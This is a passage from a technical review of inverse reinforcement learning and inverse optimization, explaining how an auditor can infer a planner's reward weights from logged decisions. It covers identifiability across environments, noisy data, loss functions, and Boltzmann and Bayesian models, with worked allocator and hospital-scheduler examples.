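Recording rewards by destination as well as by state and action does not solve the problem, because the planner's choices then depend only on the average reward over possible destinations. The data therefore can't show how the reward varies among them. Skalse and colleagues prove that the expected reward in the new environment could take any value wherever the transition probabilities have changed. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour record rewards by state and action only, and reach a less extreme result for planners that randomize. They find that a recovered reward is sure to transfer to all nearby dynamics and all levels of the safety limits only if the auditor has identified it up to a single constant added to every reward.

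Other kinds of data can remove the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues consider, for example, a noisy judge who compares short fragments of trajectories. If the judge compared only the first step, one with the original rewards would usually prefer L, which has a reward of 1 while R has 0. One with the shaped rewards would usually prefer R, which has a reward of 9 while L has 1. Unlimited comparisons of this kind would determine the reward for every possible transition. Comparing complete trajectories would not help, because the extra reward that shaping gives at the first step is always subtracted by the end. A log of decisions contains neither kind of comparison.

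### Learning from more than one environment

With decisions alone, an auditor can separate immediate rewards from later ones by observing the planner in different environments. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to recover the reward up to a constant, under certain conditions. The auditor can observe one planner twice or two planners once each, but the reward function must be the same both times, and the planners must randomize as in the standard model. The environments must differ in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, and adding a constant must be the only change to the reward that counts as potential shaping in both.

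The example shows how a second discount factor helps. With γ = 0.9, the planner chose L 73% of the time. If it still does so with γ = 0.5, the advantage of L must be immediate, since discounting later rewards more heavily made no difference. If the share falls to 64%, the whole advantage comes from the rewards at A and B. The auditor can thus use two observations to separate r_L − r_R from r_A − r_B, but still can't tell whether A and B are both valuable or both worthless, because the planner never has a choice there. For that reason, the theorem, which requires actions whose effects vary enough, doesn't apply to this example.

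In the linear program, the discount factor and the transition probabilities appear in the coefficients on the left-hand sides of the flow-balance equations. Changing them is like changing the exchange rate between two departments' computing hours, which narrowed the range of possible weights for the allocator. The starting probabilities ν(s) appear only on the right-hand sides, like the total hours available. Observing the planner from new starting states therefore can't reduce the shaping ambiguity, though it may reveal choices the auditor had not seen.

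Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn Cao and colleagues' condition into a test that a computer can run. Each policy expresses the reward in terms of one planner's unknown state values. Setting the two expressions equal gives a system of linear equations with 2n unknowns, where n is the number of states. The auditor can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix

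[I − γ₁T₁(a), I − γ₂T₂(a)], stacked over all actions a,

has rank 2n − 1, where T₁(a) and T₂(a) hold the two environments' transition probabilities under action a. The rank is the number of independent equations. The matrix doesn't depend on the planners' choices, so an auditor can run the test before collecting any data. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, as required. The test extends to three or more planners.

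If only the discount factor differs, the condition is simpler: no function of the state, apart from constants, can have the same expected value at the next step under every action. Many real problems fail this test because they contain an *exogenous variable*, one that evolves regardless of what the planner does, such as the weather or customer demand. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward then cannot be identified from any number of planners, even if the variable behaves differently in each environment. A bonus for sunny days, for example, would apply equally to every action and never affect a choice, just as a term that is the same for every option never affects a single decision.

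Failing to identify the reward often does no harm to forecasts. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of company investment with 400 states, in which productivity is exogenous. With two companies facing volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04, the rank was 552, below the 799 required for identification. Even so, every reward that explained both companies' behavior gave the correct policy at a volatility of 0.6. In general, the observed environments are enough to forecast behavior in a new one if and only if observing a planner there would not narrow the set of possible rewards further. Ambiguity about how productivity affects the reward would matter if companies could influence productivity.

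A short list of candidate terms can remove the ambiguity. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, the same two companies were enough to identify all three weights exactly. In the hospital, a list with only backlog days and overtime shifts would exclude the bonus for clearing a backlog by assumption, without evidence from the log.

An auditor may be able to identify a planner's reward from a single environment if the planner has a deadline. With one step left, the planner's policy depends only on immediate rewards, and with two steps left, it also depends on what follows, so each number of remaining steps acts like a separate environment. Cao and colleagues show that this can identify the reward up to a constant if the reward does not change over time and the auditor knows the payoff at the deadline. For example, a horizon of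 d + 1 steps is enough if each action has only one possible outcome, some action keeps the planner in its starting state, and every other state is at most d steps from the start. The auditor needs logs of many runs because the policy changes as the deadline approaches.

### Environments that differ too little

These theorems assume that the auditor knows each policy exactly, but a finite log gives only an estimate. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that the rank test can then be misleading. It describes two environments, each with two states, in which the planner earns 1 for each step it spends in a particular state. The planner's actions don't affect the next state in the first environment and affect it only slightly in the second. The pair passes the rank test however slight the effect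 is. But the planners' choices contain almost no information about the reward, so a reward with the opposite sign, which favours the wrong state, fits the choices of both almost perfectly. A planner trained on this reversed reward performs poorly in a third environment, where actions do determine the next state.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how much the environments differ, using the angles between their sets of shaping changes. If the angles are large enough relative to the estimation error, a reward learned from two planners transfers to any dynamics with a small loss. A reward learned from a single planner can transfer too, but the guarantee for that case covers only small changes to the dynamics.

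Two nearly identical instances can be informative about an exact planner's weights if its choice switches between them. For example, if the allocator favours the first department at an exchange rate of 2.4 and the second at 2.5, those choices together confine the ratio of its weights to a narrow range. A planner that randomizes, however, changes its choice probabilities only slightly between similar environments, so sampling error can easily hide the difference.

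### Letting the auditor choose the environment

The strongest identification result gives the auditor complete control of the dynamics. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an exact optimizer whose reward depends only on the state. They aim to identify everything about this reward except its scale and an added constant. Their method has two stages:

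1. Find the best and worst states. The auditor pairs up the states and lets the planner either stay where it is or switch to the other member of the pair. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar search finds the worst.
2. Place every other state on a scale between them. In each state, the planner can either stay forever or accept a gamble that sends it permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. By adjusting α, the auditor finds the point at which the planner is indifferent.

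The auditor can test all the states at the same time, so the number of experiments grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the required precision. For 100 states and a precision of 1% of the range, about 21 experiments are enough. The second stage works like the search for the allocator's exchange rate, but it halves the range of a probability instead.

Few auditors could rearrange a planner's world this freely. Amin and Singh also consider a fixed list of environments, from which the auditor repeatedly picks the one that guarantees the largest reduction in the set of possible rewards. With this rule, the auditor needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible method to come close to the same guarantee. They tested the rule in simulated mazes of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The best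 estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 for at least one square, but choosing several mazes in turn worked well.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address the more realistic case in which the planner randomizes and the auditor sees only sampled trajectories. The auditor knows the candidate terms and must estimate their weights. The auditor first observes the planner in each available environment in turn, until the estimate is reliable enough to guide the search, and then repeatedly selects the environment where the optimal policy is most sensitive to the combinations of weights that are still least certain. Gupta and Zhang's method for linear programs chooses test instances in a similar way.

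After n rounds, the worst loss from using the estimated reward in any of the listed environments is roughly proportional to 1/n. The length of the list affects how long the initial phase takes, but not this rate. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. In environments outside the list, part of the error may never disappear, because data from the listed environments can't reveal a part of the reward that affects no choices there.

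## How does inverse optimization handle noisy and suboptimal decisions?

Exact recovery assumes that every logged decision is optimal, and one wrong entry can make it fail. When the allocator had ten hours to divide, it chose (8, 2). If a clerk records this as (7, 3), the entry still uses all ten hours, but the first department's eight-hour limit now has slack. Only the limit on total hours is binding, so exact recovery returns equal weights. In instance 2, where each hour for the first department used two hours of capacity, the allocator chose (4, 2), which implies w₁ ≥ 2w₂. No nonzero weights satisfy both conditions, so exact recovery finds no solution once this correct record is added.

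Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, trace such conflicts to measurement errors, imperfect decisions and a wrong forward problem. When the planner is software, a log may round hours to whole numbers, a solver may reach its time limit before it finds the best schedule, and an auditor may overlook a constraint.

### Weights that fit least badly

The usual remedy is to accept some error and look for the weights that make it as small as possible. Let the weights be nonnegative and sum to 1, and measure the error by the suboptimality loss. If w₁ ≥ w₂, the best decision in instance 1 is (8, 2), so the loss on the recorded decision is

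(8w₁ + 2w₂) − (7w₁ + 3w₂) = w₁ − w₂.

In instance 2, the choice of (4, 2) has no loss if w₁ ≥ 2w₂. Otherwise the best decision is (2, 6), and the loss is

(2w₁ + 6w₂) − (4w₁ + 2w₂) = 4w₂ − 2w₁.

| Weights | Loss in instance 1 | Loss in instance 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/2) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (3/5, 2/5) | 1/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| (2/3, 1/3) | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| (5/7, 2/7) | 3/7 | 0 | 3/7 |
| (3/4, 1/4) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

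Starting from equal weights, moving 0.01 of weight to the first department adds 0.02 to the first loss and subtracts 0.06 from the second. The second loss reaches zero at w₁ = 2/3. Beyond that point the total rises, because the first loss keeps growing. Weights that favour the second department give a higher total loss than equal weights. The minimum is therefore at (2/3, 1/3), with a total loss of 1/3.

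This estimate is sensible but biased. If the allocator's true ratio is 2.5, its weights are (5/7, 2/7), and their loss of 3/7 is larger than the estimate's. Kitaoka (2026), in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, calls such estimates "compromise weights" because they balance the errors in the log against one another. The balance depends on how often each error occurs. If the log contained the wrong entry four times and the choice from instance 2 once, the minimum would move to equal weights, which give the wrong forecast for instance 2.

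The estimated ratio of 2 is also the exchange rate in instance 2. Estimates often match a constraint in this way when the objective is linear. Chan and colleagues proved that when a single decision lies inside the feasible set and nothing else restricts the costs, the coefficients of one of the constraints are always a best-fitting cost vector. *An Ensemble Learning Framework for Model Fitting and Evaluation* shows that minimizing the suboptimality loss over many feasible decisions from the same problem gives the same result as fitting their average. An auditor with a log of imprecise decisions could therefore recover the machines' exchange rate and mistake it for the planner's preferences.

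### Four measures of error

The *distance loss* compares decisions instead of scores. Under any weights with w₁ > w₂, the optimal decision in instance 1 is (8, 2), and its squared distance from the recorded (7, 3) is 1² + 1² = 2. Equal weights reduce this to zero, but they make (2, 6) optimal in instance 2, at a squared distance of 20 from the observed (4, 2). The smallest possible total is 2, and the weights that achieve it are those with w₁ ≥ 2w₂, which are exactly the weights consistent with a correct log. The suboptimality loss favoured weights closer to equality because a misplaced hour lowers the score less under them, whereas the distance loss counts that hour the same under all weights with w₁ > w₂.

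The *variational-inequality loss* applies to any smooth convex objective f that the planner minimizes. A feasible decision x̂ is optimal exactly when ∇f(x̂)·(x − x̂) ≥ 0 for every feasible x, meaning that no move towards another feasible decision would start to lower the cost. The loss is the smallest nonnegative ε for which

∇f(x̂)·(x − x̂) ≥ −ε for every feasible x.

Aswani and colleagues attribute this approach to Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis. For a feasible decision and a linear objective, it is the same as the suboptimality loss.

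The *KKT loss*, which Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd used in their shopper simulation, measures how far a decision is from satisfying the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. For the recorded decision (7, 3) and weights of (2/3, 1/3), multipliers of 1/3 on the total-hours limit and 1/3 on the first department's limit satisfy the gradient equation. But the first department is one hour below its limit, which violates complementary slackness by 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, the same as the suboptimality loss. The two losses can differ, because the multipliers that minimize the KKT loss may violate the gradient equation slightly to reduce the violation of other conditions.

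| Loss | What it measures | Computing cost | With noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimality | Score lost compared with the best decision | One linear program if the forward problem is linear and the weights are nonnegative | Can converge to wrong weights |
| Variational inequality | Largest improvement that the gradient predicts | Convex problem | Can converge to wrong weights |
| KKT | Violations of the optimality conditions | Convex problem | Can converge to wrong weights |
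| Distance | Gap between the observed decision and the nearest optimal one | NP-hard in general | Consistent under certain conditions |

The computing requirements for the variational-inequality and KKT losses assume that the forward problem is convex, its constraints are known, and its objective is linear in the unknown weights. A planner that makes whole-number decisions solves a nonconvex problem, and Kitaoka notes that methods based on KKT conditions or duality do not extend to such problems. The suboptimality loss still works for them because computing it requires only a forward solver.

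If the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, a small distance guarantees a small suboptimality loss, but the reverse is not true. Under weights of (0.51, 0.49), the recorded decision (7, 3) scores only 0.02 less than the best decision but differs from it by an hour in each department.

Two versions of the same loss can give different estimates of a planner's objective. Chan and colleagues give an example with two variables and one decision inside the feasible set. Minimizing the difference between the decision's cost and the lowest possible cost gives a cost vector proportional to (2, −3). Minimizing that difference as a fraction of the lowest cost gives (−2, −1). The planner therefore appears to favor lower values of the first variable under the first measure and higher values under the second.

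### Why more data may not help

A consistent estimator converges to the true weights as data accumulate. Aswani and colleagues used an example with one variable to prove that the variational-inequality and KKT methods are not consistent. The planner minimizes x² − (θ + u)x, where x must be between 0 and 10. The auditor knows the input u and wants to estimate θ, whose true value is 10. Without the limits, the best x would be (θ + u)/2. On half the days u is 0 and the planner chooses 5. On the other days u is 20, so the planner would choose 15 but is limited to 10. Each recorded choice is 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability, so the log contains 4, 6, 9 and 11 in equal proportions.

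On days when u is 20, every θ from 0 to 10 leads to the same decision, 10, so those days add the same distance loss for every θ and don't affect the estimate. The records from the other days average 5, so the distance method correctly estimates θ = 10.

The variational-inequality method treats the same days differently. At a record of 9, the slope of the objective is 18 − 20 − θ, or −(2 + θ), so moving up by 1 to the limit appears to lower the objective by 2 + θ. The recording error is always 1, but the loss it causes grows with θ, which pulls the estimate down. As the data accumulate, this method converges to 9.84 and the KKT method to 6.59.

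The bias can be much larger in linear problems, where optimal decisions almost always lie on the boundary of the feasible set. Aswani and colleagues simulated a planner that minimizes (θ + u)x, with x between −1 and 1 and a true θ of 1. The average errors in θ over 100 repetitions were:

| Observations | Distance | Variational inequality | KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
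| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.48 | 0.82 |

The methods that need less computation did better in a quadratic problem, where more of the optimal decisions lay away from the limits. With 30 observations, the KKT method was slightly more accurate than the distance method, with an error of 0.23 against 0.25. With 1,000 observations, it was less accurate, with an error of 0.024 against 0.006. An auditor with a short log may therefore lose little accuracy by using a method that needs less computation, if the planner is seldom at its limits.

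### What the distance method requires

The proof that the distance method is consistent requires a convex forward problem whose feasible set is bounded and has an interior, and a closed and bounded set of possible parameter values. The recording errors must average zero, have finite variance and be independent of the inputs and the true decisions. The instances must also identify the parameters, and ties between optimal decisions must have probability zero.

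Minimizing the distance loss is also computationally hard. Aswani and colleagues show this with an NP-hard problem about three-way tables, such as sales by shop, product and month. Given a table, the task is to find the closest one in which every entry is one number for the shop times one for the product times one for the month. They construct a forward problem whose solution is exactly such a product of three numbers, so any method that could always minimize the distance loss could also solve the table problem. Each forward problem is trivial, so all the difficulty comes from the fitting. Without noise, an auditor can fit a convex model in polynomial time if the constraints are known and the objective is linear in the unknown weights.

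*An Ensemble Learning Framework for Model Fitting and Evaluation* shows that inverse optimization is easier when every observation comes from the same linear problem and the costs can have any sign, because solving one convex problem for each constraint is then enough. But a log of decisions from a single problem rarely identifies the weights.

For the general case, Aswani and colleagues propose two algorithms. The first computes the distance loss at each point on a grid of possible parameter values, solving a convex problem each time, and keeps the best point. With 100 values per parameter, three parameters require a million convex problems and five require ten billion, so they recommend it for at most four or five parameters. With linear objectives, a tiny change in the weights can make the optimal decision jump from one corner to another, and a grid could miss the right value. The algorithm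 therefore measures the distance to the nearest decision that is within a small tolerance of optimal.

The second algorithm can handle more parameters. It smooths the log by averaging decisions the planner made under similar inputs, so most recording errors cancel out. It then minimizes the suboptimality loss of the smoothed decisions, which is a convex problem. In a simulation with 100 parameters and 1,000 observations, its error was 2.7, compared with 8.2 for the variational-inequality method and 17.8 for the KKT method. However, the consistency proof requires a strictly convex objective, so it doesn't cover linear planners like the allocator. The algorithm's estimates should also converge more slowly than those from the grid.

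### Good forecasts and true weights

Aswani and colleagues use the term *risk consistency* for the weaker guarantee of good forecasts without necessarily recovering the true weights. The forecasts become as accurate as the chosen model allows, even if the model is wrong. The distance method has this property when the objective is strictly convex. For linear objectives, the guarantee covers only forecasts that allow any decision within a fixed tolerance of optimal.

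As in the shopper simulation, a wrong model can still forecast well. In one test, the planner minimized 1.5x² − (1 + u)x, while the fitted model was x² − (θ + u)x, so no value of θ was correct. With the distance method, the squared forecast error, excluding the part that noise makes unavoidable, fell from 0.022 with 10 observations to 0.002 with 1,000. The KKT method had a lower error with 10 observations, 0.017, but its error fell only to 0.013 with 1,000.

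Aswani and colleagues also tested the methods on people who set a thermostat in a university building in Berkeley. The model assumed that occupants balanced a preferred temperature, which rose with the outdoor temperature, against a wish to save energy. The researchers fitted it to up to 1,000 settings and forecast 14,500 others. The distance method had a mean squared error of 1.31, compared with about 2.2 for the other two methods, so its typical error was about 1.1°F rather than 1.5°F. The test supports the method's forecasts, but it can't show whether the estimated trade-off between comfort and energy was right, because nobody knew the occupants' true preferences.

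### Outliers and repeated decisions

Any method that averages errors is sensitive to large mistakes. If nine records show (8, 2) and a typing error turns the tenth into (80, 2), the average for the first department is 15.2 hours, but the median is still 8. Shahmoradi and Lee (2022) use quantiles (the median is one) to make inverse linear optimization less sensitive to outliers. Mohajerin Esfahani and co-authors (2018) apply *distributionally robust optimization* to the suboptimality loss. Their approach chooses weights that keep the worst-case expected loss low across a set of probability distributions close to the observed data. Both approaches limit the influence of unreliable data, but neither can supply information missing from the log.

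Repeated records of one decision allow a simpler remedy. The standard distance method finds a separate optimal decision near each record, so the problem grows with the log. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* instead fits one decision to all the records. With squared distances, it averages the records and finds the nearest decision that could be optimal under some nonzero cost vector. If the errors average zero and their mean squared length is σ², the expected distance between the estimated and true decisions after K records is at most

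2σ/√K.

For example, if each department's recorded hours have a standard error of 0.5 hours, 50 records bring the expected error below 0.2 hours.

As with the misrecorded (7.5, 2.4) earlier, a small error can leave only the limit on total hours binding, which would imply equal weights. A second stage therefore moves the estimate to a nearby corner if doing so doesn't make the fit to the records much worse. If the true decision is a corner, the probability of finding it approaches 1 as the number of records grows.

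In simulations with 50 variables and 10,000 records, pooling took about 8 milliseconds with squared distances. The standard mixed-integer formulation reached its ten-minute limit even with 100 records. In problems with 10 variables, the second stage found the exact decision in 75% of cases with 10 records and in every case with 1,000. With 50 variables, it found the exact decision in no cases with 10 records and in 90% of cases with 10,000.

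Yet the estimated cost vectors barely resembled the true ones. Before the second stage, at least 95% of them made the true decision optimal, but the median cosine of the angle between the estimated and true vectors was 0.07 to 0.23, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Removing the noise did not identify the weights, as is the case with any repeated instance.

### When the planner makes the mistakes

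Pooling and the distance method both rely on errors that average to zero. This is plausible for recording errors, which can put an entry on either side of the true decision or even outside the feasible set. But a working scheduler can carry out only feasible decisions, even when it makes mistakes. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* points out that if the true optimum is unique and every record is feasible, the errors cannot average to zero unless there are none, because every mistake lowers the score.

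Suppose the allocator should always choose (8, 2) in instance 1, but its solver stops early on half the days and returns (7, 3). The log is accurate, and the average decision is (7.5, 2.5) however many days are recorded. Pooling converges to this average and gives equal weights. The second stage rejects (8, 2) because it fits the records too poorly. The ordinary distance method also gives equal weights, under which both decisions are exactly optimal. From instance 1 alone, an auditor can't tell whether the planner favours the first department but sometimes errs, or weights both departments equally and makes no mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning usually addresses this problem with a probabilistic model of the planner's mistakes.

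### Learning weights that do better

Kitaoka's outperformance inverse optimization looks for weights whose optimal decision is at least as good as the observed one on every component, rather than weights that explain a flawed planner's decisions. Each component is signed so that larger values are better. The loss is the highest score of any feasible decision minus the highest score among feasible decisions at least as good as the observed one on every component. Computing it takes two runs of a forward solver, so the method also works for integer problems.

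Suppose the allocator chooses (7, 2) in instance 1 and leaves an hour idle. With weights that sum to 1, the suboptimality loss is smallest at equal weights, where it is 0.5. The outperformance loss is zero whenever w₁ ≥ w₂, because (8, 2) is then optimal and gives both departments at least as much as (7, 2). Minimizing the outperformance loss therefore counts the idle hour as a mistake and recovers the same range of weights as if a perfect planner had chosen (8, 2). But if the allocator chooses (7, 3), no other feasible decision is at least as good for both departments, so the two losses are equal.

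The loss isn't convex, so the algorithms may stop at weights that are only locally best. In five experiments, Kitaoka replaced the suboptimality loss with the new one in several optimization methods. This brought the predicted decisions closer to outperforming the observed ones in 14 of 15 comparisons. If the learned weights have a unique optimal solution that outperforms the planner's decision in all N observed cases, the probability that this won't hold in a new case falls roughly in proportion to 1/N.

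This is useful for building a better scheduler, but an auditor wants to know what the existing one favours. An allocator that chooses (8, 1) may have left an hour idle by mistake, or it may place no value on the second department. The outperformance loss accepts any weights with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ 0, so it does not flag behaviour that an auditor might need to investigate. Kitaoka also proves that for a certain class of feasible sets, equal weights always have zero loss, whatever the planner did. Instance 1, which divides whole hours, is an example. Adding the idle hours to any allocation gives one that uses all ten, and every such allocation is optimal under equal weights. Zero loss for equal weights therefore gives no information about the planner's preferences in this instance.

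### How good is the fit?

The size of a loss means little without a comparison, since 0.5 could be large for one planner and negligible for another. Chan and colleagues therefore propose a *coefficient of complementarity*, modelled on the R² statistic from regression:

ρ = 1 − (error of the best-fitting cost vector) / (average error over the constraints).

The average has one term for each constraint. With the suboptimality loss, each term is the loss under a cost vector proportional to that constraint's coefficients. The goodness-of-fit coefficient therefore compares the loss of the best fit with the expected loss from picking one of these vectors at random. A value of 1 means that some cost vector explains the decision exactly, and 0 means that the best fit is no better than the average.

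For the allocation (7, 2), three vectors with nonnegative weights are relevant. Their losses are 0.5 for (1/2, 1/2), 1 for (1, 0) and 4 for (0, 1), which average 1.83. The smallest loss is 0.5, so ρ is 1 − 0.5/1.83, or about 0.73. An auditor can also score a stated objective by using its loss in place of the smallest loss. A claim that only the second department counts would score about −1.2, much worse than a random pick.

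The coefficient depends on where the constraints lie, though not on their units. If the second department could use nine hours instead of six, ρ would rise to 0.82 with no change in the allocator's decision or preferences. Chan and colleagues say that no universal threshold separates a good fit from a bad one, and recommend looking at how ρ changes between models. Removing restrictions on the costs or adding candidate terms can never lower the best achievable fit, so a high ρ may only reflect a flexible model. For one prostate cancer treatment plan, a model with six goals had a ρ of 0.947, and using 18 goals raised ρ only to 0.948.

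A second example shows that a nearly perfect fit can come with absurd weights. Chan and colleagues computed an optimal production plan for a year from known hourly costs, altered it slightly, and tried to recover the costs. They scaled every estimate so that overtime cost $21:

| Model | Regular time | Overtime | Idle time | Inventory | Backorders | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True costs | 14 | 21 | 8 | 4 | 17 | – |
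| Manager's initial assumptions | 6 | 21 | 24 | 2 | 25 | 0.426 |
| No assumption about idle time | 6 | 21 | 0.0035 | 2 | 6 | 0.846 |
| Higher regular-time cost allowed | 12 | 21 | 1.5 | 4 | 10.5 | 0.906 |
| No assumptions | 42 | 21 | 21 | 209,895 | 21 | 0.999 |

The last model fits best, but it estimates the cost of storing an hour's production at $209,895 instead of $4. An error in the log can also produce a perfect score. The wrongly recorded allocation of (7, 3) has a ρ of 1 because equal weights explain it exactly.

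A poor fit shows that something in the model or the data is wrong, but not what. For the production plan, Chan and colleagues list poor planning, wrong assumptions about costs and inaccurate demand forecasts as possible causes. A goal or constraint missing from the model could have the same effect. The pattern of errors across many decisions may help separate these explanations. If the allocator sometimes gives the first department an hour too many and sometimes the second, careless planning or recording is a plausible cause. If it gives the second department an extra hour every Friday, the auditor should look for a rule or goal missing from the model.

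## How does inverse reinforcement learning handle mistakes?

When the allocator's solver stopped early on half the days, the log contained equal numbers of (8, 2) and (7, 3), and inverse optimization gave both departments equal weight. Inverse optimization treats a mistake as a residual, an amount of loss or distance to minimize, and usually assumes little about which mistakes are likely. Early inverse reinforcement learning did much the same. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) credits Ratliff and co-authors (2006) with the first explicit treatment of suboptimal behaviour, which used slack variables to let other policies beat the observed one by a small margin. Most later methods use a probability model in which mistakes that lose more reward are rarer, so the frequency of each mistake is evidence about the objective.

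### Boltzmann choice

The usual model is *Boltzmann choice*, the same model of random choice that most identification theorems assume. With β in place of 1/λ, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ):

π(a|s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)),

where Q(s, a) is again the long-run value of an action and the sum runs over all actions available in state s. At β = 0 the planner chooses completely at random, and as β grows it approaches exact optimization. For any two actions a and b, the sum cancels, leaving

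ln(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = β(Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)).

With β = 1, a value gap of 1 gives the 73 to 27 split from the earlier example, and a gap of 2 gives 88 to 12. An exact optimizer would pick the better action every time in both cases, so we could infer from its log which action it prefers but not how strongly. The strength of a preference is also hard to infer when mistakes are very rare. At a gap of 10, the planner errs about once in 22,000 decisions, so 1,000 logged decisions are too few to distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 20.

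An auditor can recover only the product of β and the gap from the frequencies. A careless planner with β = 1 and a gap of 1 behaves like a careful one with β = 10 and a gap of 0.1. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel models, notes that researchers must therefore fix the scale before they can work out what travellers would pay to save time. Skalse and Abate (2022) showed in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a wrong β is harmless, because the recovered reward still ranks all policies correctly. This holds only if β stays constant. If a scheduler has less computing time on busy days, its choices may become more random, and an auditor who assumes a constant β would conclude that its preferences weaken on those days.

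Economists derive the same formula without assuming that the decision-maker makes mistakes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model in which the decision-maker always picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a part of the reward that the researcher can't see. If these hidden parts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those of Boltzmann choice. A scheduler that postpones the "wrong" patient 27% of the time may therefore be responding to something missing from the log, such as a doctor's note. An auditor can't tell from the frequencies alone whether these choices are mistakes or responses to hidden information. Submitting the same case repeatedly, with every input identical, can help, since a planner whose choices vary only because of hidden inputs will repeat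 its choice.

Versions of the model also differ in how the planner values the future. Skalse and colleagues distinguish a *Boltzmann-rational* policy, which values each action as if all later choices will be optimal, from a *maximum causal entropy* policy, which adds a bonus for randomness at every step. Suppose action L leads to a state with one option, action R leads to a state with two, and all rewards are zero. With β = 1 and no discounting, a Boltzmann-rational planner chooses R half the time, while a maximum-causal-entropy planner chooses it two-thirds of the time because R allows more randomness later. An auditor who assumed the second planner was Boltzmann-rational would conclude that R is worth 0.69 more than L.

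### Matching the averages in the log

Ziebart and co-authors introduced *maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning* in 2008. The method starts from the average total of each feature in the log, such as backlog days or overtime shifts. Many probability distributions over trajectories have those averages, and the method selects the one with the most entropy, which adds the fewest assumptions beyond the averages. The probability of a trajectory is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, as *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rusu, Praturu and colleagues, 2026) explains. This is Boltzmann choice among whole trajectories, with β absorbed into the reward.

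To fit the weights, the auditor starts with a guess, computes the average features under the model, and raises the weight of any feature that is more common in the log than in the model. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the problem is convex. The daily update for inverse optimization had a similar form, but it compared the observed decision with a single best forecast instead of an average. The loss functions are related too. For one observed decision x̂ with score w·x̂, the maximum-entropy loss, divided by β, is

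(1/β) ln Σ exp(βw·x) − w·x̂,

where the sum runs over all feasible decisions. As β grows, the first term approaches the best feasible score, and the whole expression becomes the suboptimality loss.

A finite β can lead to a different conclusion about the allocator. For simplicity, this example covers only the five whole-hour allocations that use all ten hours. Each hour moved from the first department to the second changes the score by the same amount, so each step down the table multiplies the probability by the same factor. The first department gets 7.5 hours on average in the log, which corresponds to a factor of about 0.34.

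| Allocation | Share of log | Equal weights | Best Boltzmann fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 2) | 50% | 20% | 66% |
| (7, 3) | 50% | 20% | 23% |
| (6, 4) | 0% | 20% | 8% |
| (5, 5) | 0% | 20% | 3% |
| (4, 6) | 0% | 20% | 1% |

The fit implies that β(w₁ − w₂) is about 1.07, so the allocator favours the first department. That is correct, whereas minimizing the distance loss gave equal weights. But the conclusion depends on assuming that an indifferent allocator would spread its choices evenly over all five options, which a solver that breaks ties in a fixed way would not do. The fit is also poor, since it gives (7, 3) less than half its actual share, which suggests that the mistakes don't follow the Boltzmann model.

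### A probability for each objective

Maximum-entropy methods usually return one set of weights. *Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, assigns a probability to each candidate reward. The auditor starts with a *prior*, the probability they give each reward before seeing the log. They multiply it by the probability of the logged choices under that reward, then rescale the results to sum to 1, which gives the *posterior*.

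Suppose the hospital must postpone one scan on each of ten days, and the scheduler postpones an inpatient's scan seven times and an outpatient's three times. The auditor considers three possible values for the extra penalty for delaying an outpatient, gives them equal prior probability, and assumes the scheduler follows a Boltzmann choice model with β = 1.

| Extra cost of delaying an outpatient | Posterior after 10 days | Posterior after 100 days in the same proportions |
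|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | over 99.9% |
| 0 | 31% | 0.03% |
| −1 | 1% | practically 0% |

A promise of equal treatment is still plausible after ten days of logs but not after a hundred. The auditor can therefore use the posterior to judge whether the log is long enough to support a finding. The posterior also preserves ambiguity that more data can't remove. For instance, if two rewards differ only by potential shaping, their relative probabilities remain the same as in the prior.

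Calculating the posterior exactly is impractical when there are many unknown weights. Rawat and Rust describe Markov chain Monte Carlo methods, which draw a sample of rewards from the posterior instead. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, note that practitioners usually prefer maximum-entropy methods because they scale better to large problems. With either approach, the uncertainty estimate covers only the possibilities included in the model. If the real mistakes follow a pattern the model leaves out, more data can make the auditor increasingly certain of a wrong answer.

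### Goals and systematic irrationality

Under Boltzmann choice, the best action is always the most frequent one, but people often repeat the same mistake, and programs can too. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an auditor can't infer both the reward and the kind of irrationality from behaviour alone, even by favouring simple explanations.

They describe a decision-maker by a reward function and a planning procedure that turns the reward into a policy. For any reward whatever, some procedure produces the observed policy. A scheduler that always postpones inpatients could have any of these combinations:

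- a procedure that ignores the reward and always postpones inpatients, with a reward of zero;
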